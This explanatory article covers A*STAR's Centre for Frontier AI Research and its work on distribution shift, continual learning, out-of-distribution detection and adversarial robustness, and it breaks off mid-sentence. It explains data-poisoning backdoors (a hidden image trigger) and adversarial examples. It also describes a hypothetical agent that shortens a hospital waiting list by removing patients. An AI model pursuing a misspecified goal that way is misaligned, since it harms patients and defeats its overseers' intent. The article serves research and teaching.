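# Resilient and safe AI and continual learning at A*STAR's Centre for Frontier AI Research

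## What is CFAR, and what does it mean by resilient and safe AI?

The Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR, pronounced "see far") is a public artificial intelligence laboratory in Singapore. It belongs to the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), the country's lead public research and development agency. It is not the Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit with the same acronym. When CFAR opened, one of its three research areas was called "Resilient & Safe AI". The idea was that an AI system should keep working when the world differs from its training data, or recover if it fails.

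Ivor Tsang, a machine learning researcher, has directed the centre since January 2022. According to his A*STAR staff profile, *Prof Ivor Tsang*, he has also led Singapore's national initiative on trustworthy foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks) since 2024. A*STAR now gives the centre's founding year as 2022, but its page for doctoral applicants lists 2021. CFAR does what A*STAR calls use-inspired basic research, meaning fundamental work chosen with a practical use in mind.

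Labels in A*STAR's *Our Team* indicate that several of CFAR's investigators came from two older A*STAR institutes, one for information and communications technology and one for high performance computing. A*STAR merged those institutes into the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing, which began work on 1 July 2026. CFAR is now one of the new institute's centres. A*STAR's organisation chart also shows a separate "Safety & Security" chapter under another head, so CFAR is not the only part of the agency whose remit includes safety.

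### One classifier, two hospitals

Suppose engineers train a program to flag pneumonia in chest X-rays, using scans from one hospital labelled with radiologists' diagnoses. They adjust the program's parameters until its average error on those scans is small. Let P be the distribution of patients, machines and illnesses at that hospital. Training reduces R(P), the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over P, where x is a scan, y is the correct diagnosis, f(x) is the program's answer and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer.

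A second hospital installs the program. The hospital's scanner produces darker images and its patients are older, so its scans follow a different distribution, Q. This difference between P and Q is called distribution shift. Patients there depend on R(Q), which nobody has minimised, and a low R(P) does not limit R(Q) unless P and Q are close. The program is robust to the shift if R(Q) stays low with its parameters unchanged.

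An adversarial example is a scan x + δ that an attacker has deliberately altered to make the program fail. The attacker searches for a change δ that makes ℓ(f(x + δ), y) large while staying under some small size ε, often too small to see. A new scanner also changes images, but not in ways chosen to exploit the program's weak spots, so a program that copes well with the scanner may still fail on an adversarial example.

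Data poisoning happens earlier, in the training set. Suppose somebody secretly adds a few hundred scans with a small white square in the corner, all labelled healthy. The program learns to read ordinary scans correctly and to answer "healthy" whenever the square appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor. An ordinary accuracy test won't detect it, because the test scans have no squares.

Once the second hospital notices that the program is failing, it can collect its own labelled scans and train the program further. If it trains on the new scans alone, though, the updates overwrite parameters that the program needed for the old ones, and accuracy at the first hospital may collapse. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the attempt to avoid it. Data arrive in stages, P₁, P₂ and so on, and after each stage the error should be low on all the distributions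 so far, even though little or none of the earlier data is still available. Hospitals, for example, often cannot share old scans for privacy reasons. A harder variant, class-incremental learning, adds new categories at later stages. The program might learn pneumonia first and tuberculosis later, and must then distinguish all its diagnoses without being told which stage a scan belongs to.

A more modest precaution is out-of-distribution detection, in which the program identifies a scan that is unlike anything in its training data and passes it to a radiologist. This does not fix the program, but it avoids a confident wrong answer.

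### Withstand the shift, or recover from it

In its *Research Focus*, A*STAR argues that the pillar is needed because models fit their training data closely and can fail when the data they meet in use differ. In some applications, the failure can be catastrophic. A*STAR therefore wants models to be safe, meaning that they withstand such shifts, and resilient, meaning that they recover from shifts they cannot withstand.

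The hospital example shows why the first two steps are uncontroversial. The third depends on the use. A film recommender does little damage when its viewers are unfamiliar, but A*STAR named higher-stakes applications when it opened the centre, including self-driving vehicles and automated disease diagnosis. The last step includes both withstanding a shift and recovering from one. Withstanding it prevents the harm, while recovery begins after some harm has probably occurred, because somebody has to notice the wrong diagnoses, gather correct ones, retrain the program and check the result. Resilience in the sense of recovery shortens a failure, which may help a great deal when a hospital's patients change slowly but does almost nothing for the people in a car that misreads a stop sign at a junction.

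Neither word has a settled meaning, even within Singapore's AI research community. *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI* (2023), a study for the National Research Foundation, Singapore, came out a month after CFAR opened. Ong Yew Soon, A*STAR's chief AI scientist, led the study team, which included a CFAR scientist. In the study, safe AI preserves privacy, data security and confidentiality, and resilient AI keeps its predictive accuracy under adversarial attack. The study's "resilient" is therefore close to CFAR's "safe", and its "safe" covers a separate subject. The team acknowledged that the qualities on its list overlap and have no clear boundaries.

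CFAR divided the pillar into four areas:

- attacks on models and defences against them, with backdoors in face recognition and adversarial attacks in medical diagnosis as illustrations
- robustness to data shifts, where the data in use drift away from the training data without any attacker
- continual learning, which A*STAR expects to let models adjust to such shifts and recover from them
- explainable AI, the study of how and why a model arrives at a prediction

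The first two areas serve safety as CFAR uses the term, and continual learning is the only one of the four that A*STAR links to recovery. The areas are in some tension, because a program that keeps learning after deployment accepts new data from the field, and each update gives an attacker another chance to poison that data. For example, a hospital that retrains its classifier every month has to protect the training set each time.

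Explanation fits the scheme less obviously, since it neither withstands a shift nor repairs the damage. A*STAR includes it because knowing how and why a model made a prediction helps people build safeguards and trust the model. The X-ray program shows how explanation could help with safeguards. Suppose the first hospital's portable scanner, which nurses wheel to the sickest patients, prints a small letter on each image. The program may learn to associate the letter with pneumonia. Its accuracy on that hospital's own scans would look excellent and would not reveal the shortcut. A map of the image regions that most influenced the answer would highlight the letter, and engineers could remove it before the program reached a second hospital. Used this way, explanation lets engineers find the fault before the shift, which neither accuracy figures nor continual learning can do.

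The argument has two weak points. An explanation protects people only if someone looks at it and has the power to act. It also has to be faithful to what happens inside the model, and one constructed afterwards can look sensible while missing the real cause. If people trust a bad explanation, they become less careful, which makes matters worse.

### From three research areas to four pillars

A*STAR officially opened CFAR on 7 December 2022 and announced three research areas: artificial general intelligence, Resilient & Safe AI, and Sustainable AI, which concerned the energy and data that models consume. In the announcement, A*STAR described "safer and more robust AI models" able to recover from distribution shifts, but did not clearly separate withstanding from recovering. By May 2024, the menu on A*STAR's *News* page for CFAR listed five pillars, with AI for science and the theory of optimisation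 added. The same five appeared in A*STAR's news item *27 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026*, dated 14 May 2026.

The pillar's contents had begun to change before then. A*STAR's *Fundamental AI*, a short undated list of CFAR's capabilities, describes Resilient and Safe AI as "robust and secure AI technologies" and no longer mentions recovery. In *Advancing Trustworthy and Responsible AI*, a talk from August 2025, CFAR scientist Zhang (2025) kept the pillar's name as a heading and divided the work into two halves. The first was safety and robustness, which covered attacks, analysis of weaknesses and repair, and the second was "Ethics & Value Alignment", which meant making AI systems reflect human values and social norms. For repair, Zhang's slides listed three ways to harden a model, namely data augmentation (training on varied copies of the data), adversarial training and combining several models,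 but did not list continual learning.

A*STAR now presents CFAR under four pillars: Agentic Super Intelligence, AI for Transdisciplinary Science, Ethical and Trustworthy AI, and Optimisation in AI. It doesn't mention the old pillars when describing the new ones, so the links between them can only be inferred from their subjects. Judging by those, the subjects of Resilient & Safe AI appear to have moved mostly to two places.

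In *Ethical and Trustworthy AI*, A*STAR treats attacks and shifts as a measurement problem. Researchers are to measure how a model behaves when someone attacks its inputs or when conditions differ from its training data, and to find out how far those measurements generalise. A*STAR has also added much that the 2022 pillar lacked. It wants models that reason about differing human values in context. It wants people to know when to override an AI system, and asks how to keep long reliance on AI from eroding the judgement they need to oversee it. It plans guardrails for agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through software tools, with controls over permissions, approval and whether an action can be undone. It also adds audit, documentation and monitoring after release.

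A*STAR wants to detect drift in deployed systems "we did not build and cannot retrain". The hospital in the earlier example could retrain its classifier because it held the parameters. A hospital that rents a model from another company often cannot, so it can't use continual learning to recover. It can only monitor the system, restrict it or switch it off. A*STAR also observes that for adaptive systems "continuous learning makes one-off assessment insufficient", which makes continual learning a concern for auditors as well as the remedy it was in 2022. If the classifier keeps learning, the version a regulator certified in January is not the version running in June.

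Continual improvement has moved to A*STAR's *Agentic Super Intelligence (ASI)*. Under the old pillar, learning was meant to restore performance after a shift had damaged it. The new one aims for systems that keep acquiring knowledge, improve themselves and grow more capable across domains, while remaining controllable and reliable. In one strand, agents would verify their own reasoning, detect failures and correct mistakes before they act, which is closer to prevention than the 2022 goal of recovery was. A CFAR job advertisement from September 2026, A*STAR's *Scientist, Centre for Frontier AI Research, IAIC* (2026), gives a hint of the emphasis. It calls for agents that improve through execution and feedback and that are "capable, reusable, and reliable", and does not list safety among the duties, though other posts may well differ.

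### The right inputs and the wrong goal

CFAR's original definition covers many kinds of failure, all of which begin with a change in the inputs. A model can also do harm on familiar inputs because it is pursuing the wrong goal.

Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent finds that it can do so by removing patients who miss one phone call. The patients, records and software are the same as in training, so there is no shift to withstand or recover from. In the notation above, R(P) is low, but the engineers chose the wrong penalty ℓ. Making this agent more robust would only help it remove patients under a wider range of conditions. Continual learning wouldn't fix the problem either if the feedback came from the same waiting list figure.

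Some failures of this kind do involve a shift. An agent might lack permission to remove patients during training, so that its goal and the hospital's happen to agree. It might then gain that permission when the hospital updates its software. The definition covers this shift but misdescribes the problem, because the agent is as competent as before and retraining it to its old level of performance would not change its goal.

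The 2026 pages partly fill this gap. A*STAR now asks, in effect, what values an AI system "has actually learned", and proposes to infer them from the system's internal representations, its decisions and its behaviour over many steps. It also asks what keeps an agent acting as intended while it plans and calls tools. Both questions apply to the waiting list agent. "Goal manipulation", which A*STAR lists among the failures testers should look for, applies less well, because it appears alongside jailbreaks and prompt injection, which outsiders do to a system, and nobody manipulated the agent in the example. The self-checking in the Agentic Super Intelligence pillar is also limited, because an agent that verifies its plans against a mistaken goal will approve them unless it also checks them against some independent statement of what people wanted.

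A*STAR lists approaches to each question. For learned values, it lists mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computations inside a model, and trajectory analysis, which studies the model's sequences of actions. For keeping an agent's behaviour within what was intended, it lists guardrails that operate while the agent runs. It reports no results for these approaches there. CFAR's idea of safety has widened since 2022 to include these questions. Evidence that the centre can answer them would have to come from its publications, and most of the work on continual learning and robustness fits the earlier, narrower idea of safety.

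### Whose papers are they?

Calling a paper "CFAR's" can mislead, because most of the papers the centre announces from the large machine learning conferences have authors from several institutions. Footnotes identify authors who are current students, former students or former researchers of the centre. In A*STAR's *28 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026*, 17 of the 28 papers have at least one such author, and 13 have a current or former student as the first-named author. In A*STAR's *14 Papers Accepted at NeurIPS 2025*, 11 of the 14 papers, which include a workshop paper, have at least one such author. This is partly due to a scheme, described in A*STAR's *Affiliated PhD Students*, that gives doctoral students access to CFAR's researchers and lets the centre benefit from the students' ideas.

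The marks show a person's status on the day of posting, which may differ from their status when they did the work. Haotian Chi, for instance, is marked as a current student in the NeurIPS list and a former student in the ICML list. The lists also do not assign papers to pillars, so a paper can be linked to Resilient & Safe AI only by its subject. CFAR's involvement varies from paper to paper. A paper on a continual learning method in the ICML list has five authors, two of whom, Tsang and Yu Xingrui, are CFAR scientists. A paper on a defence against adversarial images in the same list has eight authors, and the only visible ties to the centre are one senior scientist and one former student.

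## How do CFAR's continual learning methods add knowledge without erasing the old?

### Why new training erases old answers

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of parameters. Gradient training adjusts these parameters in small steps to lower the error on the current training examples. If those no longer include the old examples, training doesn't penalize steps that increase the error on the old ones.

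An example with two scans shows this. Suppose the X-ray program reduces each scan to two features, multiplies them by a pair of weights for each diagnosis, and picks the diagnosis with the higher score. In stage one, it learned diagnosis A from a scan with features (1, 0), which left A's weights at (0.5, 0). Stage two adds diagnosis B, with a scan at (1, 1) and starting weights of (0, 0). The usual training method turns scores into probabilities and raises the probability of the correct diagnosis. Each step adds a small multiple of (1, 1) to B's weights and subtracts the same amount from A's. If those multiples add up to s, A's weights are (0.5 − s, −s) and B's are (s, s). The program gets the new scan right once s passes 0.125, but training continues because the error keeps shrinking as the probability of B rises. Once s passes 0.25, the old scan scores higher for B than for A. At that point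 the program gives B a probability of only 62% on the new scan, so few engineers would have stopped training.

The same imbalance appears in real data. *Class-incremental Learning for Time Series* (Qiao, Suganthan and colleagues, 2024) compared continual learning methods on recordings from motion and muscle sensors. On one set of hand gestures, a method that rehearsed with synthetic copies of old data averaged 96.2% accuracy on gestures it had just learned, but its final accuracy across all the gestures was 20.3%.

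Researchers usually summarise such results with two figures, final accuracy and average accuracy. If aₜ is the accuracy after stage t on all the categories introduced so far, and T is the number of stages, then final accuracy is a_T and average accuracy is (a₁ + … + a_T)/T. A program that scores 95%, 80% and 65% over three stages has a final accuracy of 65% and an average of 80%. The average tends to be higher because the early stages have fewer categories to confuse. Neither figure shows which categories the program has forgotten. A program that has completely forgotten one of five equally common diagnoses can still have a final accuracy of 80%.

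### A loop that notices change

Two CFAR projects on continual learning won funding in the 2021 grant call of AI Singapore, a national research programme. A*STAR's *Recipient for AI Singapore Research Grant Call 2021* describes the project of Li Xiaoli, then a CFAR investigator, as a loop of five steps. The model would

1. keep track of the data distributions it has already met
2. detect new ones
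3. estimate how complex they are
4. choose data to represent them
5. adapt without forgetting any of the old distributions.

AI Singapore's *Self-aware Continuous Learning Models* lists medical images, patient records, semiconductor defects and machine faults as possible uses. The plan fits CFAR's 2022 idea of resilience well, because a system has to detect a shift before it can recover from it. AI Singapore lists no publications for the project, so evidence about the steps has to come from related work.

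Qiao and colleagues used replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training, on motion-sensor data from eight volunteers doing sports. One of the researchers, Savitha Ramasamy, is also a co-investigator on Li's project, although the paper credits another programme. Final accuracy was 73.1% when the stored examples came from only two volunteers and 79.6% when they came from all eight. Balancing each rehearsal batch across the volunteers raised it to 87.8%. Results varied widely between runs, so the ranking is suggestive at best, but it makes sense that the stored examples should cover the people the system serves.

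Detection may be the more fragile step. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025), which is not a CFAR paper, uses a drift detector to trigger updates to a store of old examples. Two of the limitations it lists would also affect Li's loop. Gradual drift produces weak or intermittent signals, so the system may react late or too often. An attacker can also delay detection by smoothing out a change, which leaves corrupted examples in the store.

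### Learning from video with little memory

Zhang Mengmi and Sun Ying's project was about recognising objects in video. AI Singapore's *Memory-efficient Online Continuous Object Recognition on Video Streams* gives the example of a supermarket, where new products arrive every day and retraining on the whole stock each day would take too much time, computing and memory. Two papers at ICCV 2023, a computer vision conference, list Zhang as an author and credit the same AI Singapore award. The award number suggests that it funded this project.

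In *Learning to Learn*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order in which categories arrive affects forgetting. They took five categories from each of three standard image sets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs) and trained on one category at a time, showing each image once. They tried all 120 possible orders. With ordinary training, accuracy over the five categories ranged from 19% to 26% depending on the order. Guessing would give 20%, so even the best order did little to prevent forgetting.

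Simple replay, with storage for about 2% of the training images, did far better. The team scored each run as 2/(β + 1/α), where α is accuracy over all the categories and β is the drop in accuracy on the first category. Replay averaged 0.99 on digits, 0.87 on clothing and 0.69 on photographs. A program with 26% accuracy cannot score above 0.52, even if it forgets nothing. Changing the order moved the score of ordinary training by at most 0.09.

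Singh and colleagues also built a program to rank the orders in advance, using how similar the categories are in a pre-trained network's representations. It ranks highest the orders whose first category is about equally distant from the others and whose last category resembles the first, so that learning the last partly rehearses the first. Its top-ranked orders beat random ones on digits and photographs but were weak on clothing. In an experiment with 242 people learning unfamiliar 3D objects, the orders that helped people overlapped with those that helped the algorithms, but the program's rankings agreed with the human results only slightly better than chance. The method may be useful to teachers, but less so to a hospital, which can't choose the order in which new diseases arrive.

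The other ICCV paper, *Label-Efficient Online Continual Object Detection in Streaming Video* (2022), is closer to a system in use. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained a program to find and name objects in video from wearable cameras. One of their two datasets covers nine months of a graduate student's life. The program receives 16 frames at a time and trains on them once, and people have labelled only some of the frames.

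The method uses two copies of one network. The fast copy trains on the labelled frames and on 16 more from a memory that holds five examples per category. The slow copy is updated only by averaging: after each step, its parameters become 99% of their old values plus 1% of the fast copy's, so it changes gradually and retains older knowledge for longer. The slow copy also labels the frames that people left unlabelled, and the fast copy trains on those labels when the slow copy's confidence exceeds 0.7.

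On the student's video, ordinary training finished at 8.4 out of 100 on a measure of detection precision, while training on all the data together reached 48.3. A standard replay method scored 36.1 with every frame labelled. With the slow copy added, it scored 40.2, or 38.4 with only a quarter of the frames labelled. At a quarter of the labels, the method's two parts, gradual averaging and self-labelling, added 1.1 and 1.3 points separately and 4.7 together.

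Before adding the slow copy, Wu and colleagues removed a weighting trick from an earlier version of the replay method. This raised its score from 22.9 to 36.1, a much larger gain than the slow copy gave. On this dataset, two of the four replay methods they tried scored less than 0.2 points higher with the slow copy and a quarter of the labels than with all the labels and no slow copy.

### VILA: exact memory on frozen features

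Replay needs old examples, which a hospital may have to delete. Analytic learning does not. Engineers take a network that somebody has already trained on a large image collection, freeze it, and use it only to turn images into features. The learning happens in one final layer, a matrix W that converts features into a score for each category. Engineers choose W to minimise the squared gap between its scores and the correct answers (1 for the right category, 0 for the rest), plus a penalty γ on large weights. This problem has an exact solution:

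W = (G + γI)⁻¹C

X holds the features, with one image per row, Y holds the correct answers, and I is the identity matrix. G and C are the running sums of XᵀX and XᵀY over the stages. Engineers can delete a stage's images once they have added its contribution to both sums.

For the same two scans, with γ = 1, the formula gives A the weights (0.5, 0) after stage one, which is where the gradient example began. Stage two adds the scan at (1, 1) for B. G then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), C has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the weights become (0.4, −0.2) for A and (0.2, 0.4) for B. The old scan scores 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, while the new one scores 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so the program classifies both correctly. Training on both scans at once would have given exactly the same weights, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

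The drawback is that the features cannot adapt. If engineers retrained the network, an old scan would produce different features, so G would no longer describe it. They could not recompute G because they no longer have the scan. If a new disease produces the same features as B, (1, 1), no choice of W can separate the two.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration*, call this problem representation rigidity. The team, which includes two CFAR scientists, presented its method, VILA, at ICML 2026. They first tested the common compromise of tuning the network on the first stage and then freezing it. When 100 categories of small photographs were split into ten stages, LoRA, a popular tuning method, gave a final accuracy of 90.6%. With 20 stages, the network was tuned on only five categories, and accuracy fell to 3.4%.

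Narrow or unstable tuning on the first stage seems a better explanation than rigidity from freezing, which Zhao and colleagues blame. An untuned network, which was just as rigid, kept 84.6% over the same 20 stages. LoRA also worked well at one setting of its main parameter (88.9%) but failed at the four others they tried.

VILA uses two networks side by side. One is an image network with small added layers, called adapters, which engineers tune on stage one and then freeze. The other is the untuned image half of CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. The tuned network supplies detail about the task, and CLIP supplies general features that the tuning might have lost.

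The two networks produce numbers on different scales, so the first calibration step divides each feature vector by its length. If one network gives (30, 40) and the other (0.6, 0.8), both become (0.6, 0.8). Without this step, the larger numbers would dominate G. VILA then joins the two vectors and passes the result through a fixed random layer that expands 1,280 features to 16,384, which makes the categories easier to separate with a single matrix.

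The second calibration step uses text. VILA takes the highest-scoring categories (five are enough) and compares CLIP's features for the image with those for phrases naming each category, such as "a blurry photo of a hot dog". It then adds each category's similarity to its score. In one case, this corrected the classification of a strawberry earring that the classifier had labeled a hot dog.

Zhao and colleagues compared VILA with ten other methods in twelve settings across eight image collections. VILA had the highest final accuracy in eleven of the settings. The table compares it with LoRanPAC, an analytic method that uses one image network, and ENGINE, which adapts a vision-language model.

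| Collection (stages) | VILA | LoRanPAC | ENGINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs (20) | 91.2% | 90.3% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions (40) | 84.2% | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| CUB, birds (20) | 89.4% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| Aircraft (20) | 65.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Cars (20) | 90.3% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| SUN, scenes (50) | 83.6% | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| Mean of all twelve settings | 85.1% | 79.6% | 77.4% |

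The 20-point gain on cars is less striking when compared with ENGINE's results, which suggest that CLIP was already good at recognising cars. Removing VILA's parts one at a time shows more clearly what each contributes. In the test on cars, a single tuned network reached 68.3%, adding CLIP's image features raised this to 84.1%, and rescaling raised it to 90.5%. The text step added only 0.1 points there, but on aircraft in 20 stages it raised accuracy from 62.0% to 65.6%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, and dropped the text step, accuracy on the same aircraft test reached 74.5%. The second network and the rescaling therefore seem to account for most of the gain, and the text step usually adds much less.

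Training took about seven minutes on average on a single graphics card, because only stage one involves gradients. Running two networks roughly doubles the number of parameters in use, to 174 million. The matrix G is 16,384 by 16,384 and takes about a gigabyte of memory at ordinary precision. Doubling the number of features would quadruple that.

### New categories are not the same as recovery

A*STAR credits VILA with "improving robustness across diverse benchmarks". Zhao and colleagues measured its accuracy as new categories were added from the same image collection, while the old categories looked the same as before. A hospital adjusting to a new scanner has a different problem, because the scans have changed while the diagnoses are the same.

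Exact memory can be a drawback when the correct label for the same features changes. Suppose one old scan at (1, 0) has the label A, and after a change of scanner a scan with the same features should have the label B. The formula with γ = 1 gives both diagnoses a score of 1/3. B scores higher only when its scans at that point outnumber A's, so a hospital with 10,000 old scans might wait a long time for the correct diagnosis. Recovering from such a change requires forgetting outdated examples, so *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* revises its stored examples when old categories change. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the tuned network assumes a consistent domain and may work poorly under drastic shifts.

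The way A*STAR groups CFAR's papers also suggests that the centre has mostly treated continual learning as a way to extend what AI can do. A*STAR's *Artificial General Intelligence* lists the centre's publications up to 2024 under its three founding research areas. Six papers with titles about continual learning, including both ICCV papers, are listed under artificial general intelligence. None of the 52 titles under Resilient & Safe AI is about continual learning, although A*STAR had named it as one of that area's four topics. The closest is *MetaRepair*, on learning to repair neural networks, and many of the others concern attacks, noisy labels or privacy. This is weak evidence, because titles don't fully describe papers and A*STAR may have sorted them by research group, but it is consistent with the experiments, which mostly test whether a model can learn more.

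### The updated model is not the one that was tested

Updates add knowledge, but they also change how the program handles unfamiliar scans, even when it retains exactly what it learned from the old ones. This makes the difference between the certified version and the running one matter more.

Suppose the hospital has a radiologist read any scan whose highest score is below 0.3. After stage one of the analytic example, an odd scan with features (0, 1) scores 0 for A and goes to the radiologist. After stage two, it scores 0.4 for B, so the program classifies it without a radiologist. This safeguard fails even though the program has forgotten nothing and still classifies both known scans correctly. Raising the threshold does not help, because the genuine example of A now also scores 0.4 and would go to the radiologist too.

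The example shows only that an update can weaken a safeguard. The three papers measured accuracy and forgetting on the categories they taught, not how often safeguards weaken in practice. There is reason to expect it in networks trained by gradients, because declining to answer a doubtful case is often learned behaviour, and later training that omits such cases can overwrite it just as it can overwrite a diagnosis. A*STAR accepted the main point in 2026 when it said that continuous learning makes one-off assessment insufficient. Banning updates would not solve the problem, because a certificate for a fixed program also loses its value when the patients change.

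VILA is easier to reassess after an update than Wu and colleagues' detector. The detector changes after every 16 frames, so testers need a frozen copy, which is out of date almost at once. After stage one, VILA changes only the final layer, so engineers can keep the old W, run the same safeguard tests on the new one before using it, and go back if it fails. They can also undo a poisoned batch exactly by subtracting its contribution from G and C, if they kept the batch or its sums. Subtraction cannot undo poisoning in stage one, because that data also shaped the frozen adapters.

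## How well do its models handle attacked inputs and unfamiliar conditions?

### A sign in fog and a sofa on the road

Continual learning updates a model after its inputs have changed. Until engineers finish the update, people rely on the existing model, and how it should handle the new inputs depends on what has changed.

Suppose a car's camera program has learned to recognise road signs from pictures taken in clear weather. In fog, a stop sign looks paler and blurrier than any sign in the training set, but the program should still recognise it as a stop sign. Researchers call this covariate shift, because the inputs have changed while the categories are the same. Now suppose a sofa has fallen off a lorry. It belongs to none of the program's categories, so any sign the program names will be wrong. The program should flag the sofa as unknown so that the car can slow down. Researchers call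 this semantic shift, and they use out-of-distribution detection to catch it.

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar images is to flag any image for which the classifier's highest probability falls below a threshold. But neural networks often assign a high probability to one category even when an image is unlike anything in their training data. Engineers therefore collect "outliers", images that belong to none of the known categories, and penalize the classifier during training for assigning any category a high probability on them. With ten categories, the penalty is smallest when the classifier gives each one 10%.

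### Why learning to flag the sofa can hide the sign

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *The Best of Both Worlds* that this penalty has a drawback that ordinary tests hardly show. A*STAR lists the paper among CFAR's in *26 Papers Accepted at NeurIPS 2024*, though only one of its six authors, Joey Tianyi Zhou, worked at the agency.

The cost arises because the same parameters handle both the sofa and the foggy sign. Neither looks like a sign in clear weather, so training that lowers the program's confidence on one tends to lower it on the other. Zhang and colleagues proved a lower limit on the average loss on shifted images:

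loss ≥ C − √(2u) − 2d

Here u is how far the detection penalty is above its minimum, C is constant for the given data and model family, and d measures how differently those models can behave on shifted images and on outliers. As detection improves, u approaches zero and the limit rises to C − 2d. If d is large, the limit is too low to matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is usually modest, because outliers are so varied that some resemble the known categories.

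The theorem is about a loss that penalises low confidence, not the share of wrong answers. A program that gives the foggy stop sign a 40% probability of being a stop sign, and a lower probability of being any other sign, is still right. Only experiments can show whether accuracy falls too.

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They added random noise to the test images to imitate new conditions and used six other image collections as unknowns. They ran a similar test on 200 categories from ImageNet, a larger collection. In the table, "missed" is the share of unknown images that a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of familiar images. The energy penalty is a variant that acts on a combination of all the category scores, and DUL is the team's own method.

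| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy with noise | CIFAR-10: unknowns missed | ImageNet-200: accuracy with noise | ImageNet-200: unknowns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 87.4% | 42.0% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| Confidence penalty | 72.6% | 6.6% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| Energy penalty | 79.0% | 3.6% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| DUL | 88.0% | 5.9% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

The confidence penalty lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points on clean CIFAR-10 images, but by almost 15 points on noisy ones. Testing only clean accuracy and detection would have made the model seem much improved.

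The team tested the energy penalty at different strengths. The weakest setting cut missed unknowns from 20.6% to 14.7% without adding errors on noisy images. The strongest cut them to 6.1% but raised the error rate on noisy images from under 10% to 24.4%.

Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL) separates the average of a program's possible probabilities from their spread, two quantities that the usual penalty ties together. The program outputs a positive number for each category, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different probabilities are. With two categories, the outputs (30, 10) and (3, 1) both give the first category an average probability of 75%, but the possible probabilities stay close to 75% for (30, 10) and vary widely for (3, 1). DUL trains the program to widen the spread on outliers and penalises any change in the average. The detector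 then uses the spread, and the classifier uses the average.

On CIFAR-10, this kept nearly all of the improvement in detection and lost no accuracy. The ImageNet result is less impressive. The other methods lost at most 1.5 points there, so there was little conflict to resolve, and DUL still missed half of the unknown images, compared with 51.6% for a detector that used the largest raw score and no outlier training. DUL also needs a collection of outliers, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and no collection can include every object that might appear on a road.

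### Uncertainty without a collection of outliers

A different team at CFAR has continued work on uncertainty. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) present DAPPr, a method whose training loop uses only ordinary labelled data. They start from the fact that probabilities must add up to one even when a program's training data included nothing relevant. An answer of 50% for each of two signs might therefore mean that the picture is ambiguous or that the program has no basis for an answer.

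DAPPr uses possibility theory, which rates each hypothesis from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (nothing counts against it). The best hypothesis must be rated 1, but the ratings need not sum to 1, so when nothing is known, every hypothesis is rated 1. In principle, the method first rates every setting of the network's parameters by how well it fits the training data. It then gives each possible prediction for a new image the rating of the best-fitting setting that would produce it.

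Nobody can search all the settings of a large network, so DAPPr trains the network to approximate the result directly. For two categories with outputs a and b, the rating of the prediction (p, 1 − p) is

(a + b)^(a + b) × (p/a)^a × ((1 − p)/b)^b

With outputs (30, 10), the prediction 75% to 25% scores 1 and an even split scores about 0.005. With (3, 1), 75% to 25% still scores highest, but the even split scores 0.59, so there is much less reason to exclude it.

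Engineers can adopt DAPPr by replacing the usual training loss with about ten lines of code, though someone still has to decide how much uncertainty should make a car slow down. Ni and colleagues report that its uncertainty estimates are as good as or better than those of comparable efficient methods, on tests that include rare categories, shifted data and language models.

### Learning to navigate in a simplified world

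Another way to prepare a program for unfamiliar conditions is to change what it learns from. Robots trained in photorealistic simulators often do badly in real rooms, partly because they learn details of the simulation. *Plan in Sandbox, Navigate in Open Worlds* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SAGE, a method that trains a vision-language model to choose where a robot should go next.

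SAGE turns digital models of indoor spaces into maps of the places a robot can reach without colliding. A standard algorithm finds the shortest path between two places. At points along the path, the system records the view ahead and alternative views to the left and right. A vision-language model writes a question about the scene and an if-then rule explaining why the path ahead was the better choice.

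Reinforcement learning then trains the model by rewarding good choices. Some training prompts include a relevant rule as a hint, and hints become rarer as performance improves. The method allows larger upward adjustments after successes with hints than after successes without them, but limits downward adjustments equally in both cases. This lets the model learn from the hints quickly without making training unstable.

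In use, the model picks a place from a set of images, and an ordinary planner drives the robot there. This division of work improves safety because, if the planner's map is right, a bad choice by the model sends the robot to the wrong room rather than into a wall.

Shen and colleagues report that SAGE scored 53.21% on A-EQA, a benchmark in which an agent explores a scene to answer questions about it. This was a 9.7% gain over the baseline, but SAGE still fails on almost half of the questions. A language model judged the answers. The team also ran SAGE on a physical robot indoors and called the transfer encouraging. The test settings were therefore mostly rooms, although the paper's title refers to "open worlds".

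### Training against the worst change

Adversarial robustness means a low loss under the worst change of a bounded size that an attacker could make. In the notation used for the X-ray program, it is the average over P of

max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), over every change δ no larger than ε

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many pixel values. Suppose a simple program multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change every value by ε can lower the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

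Attackers usually use gradients to search for input changes that make a neural network fail. They nudge each pixel in the direction that increases the loss, reduce any change that exceeds the allowed limit, and repeat. This search may not find the worst allowed change, so the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against that change.

Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. If θ stands for the program's parameters, the aim is

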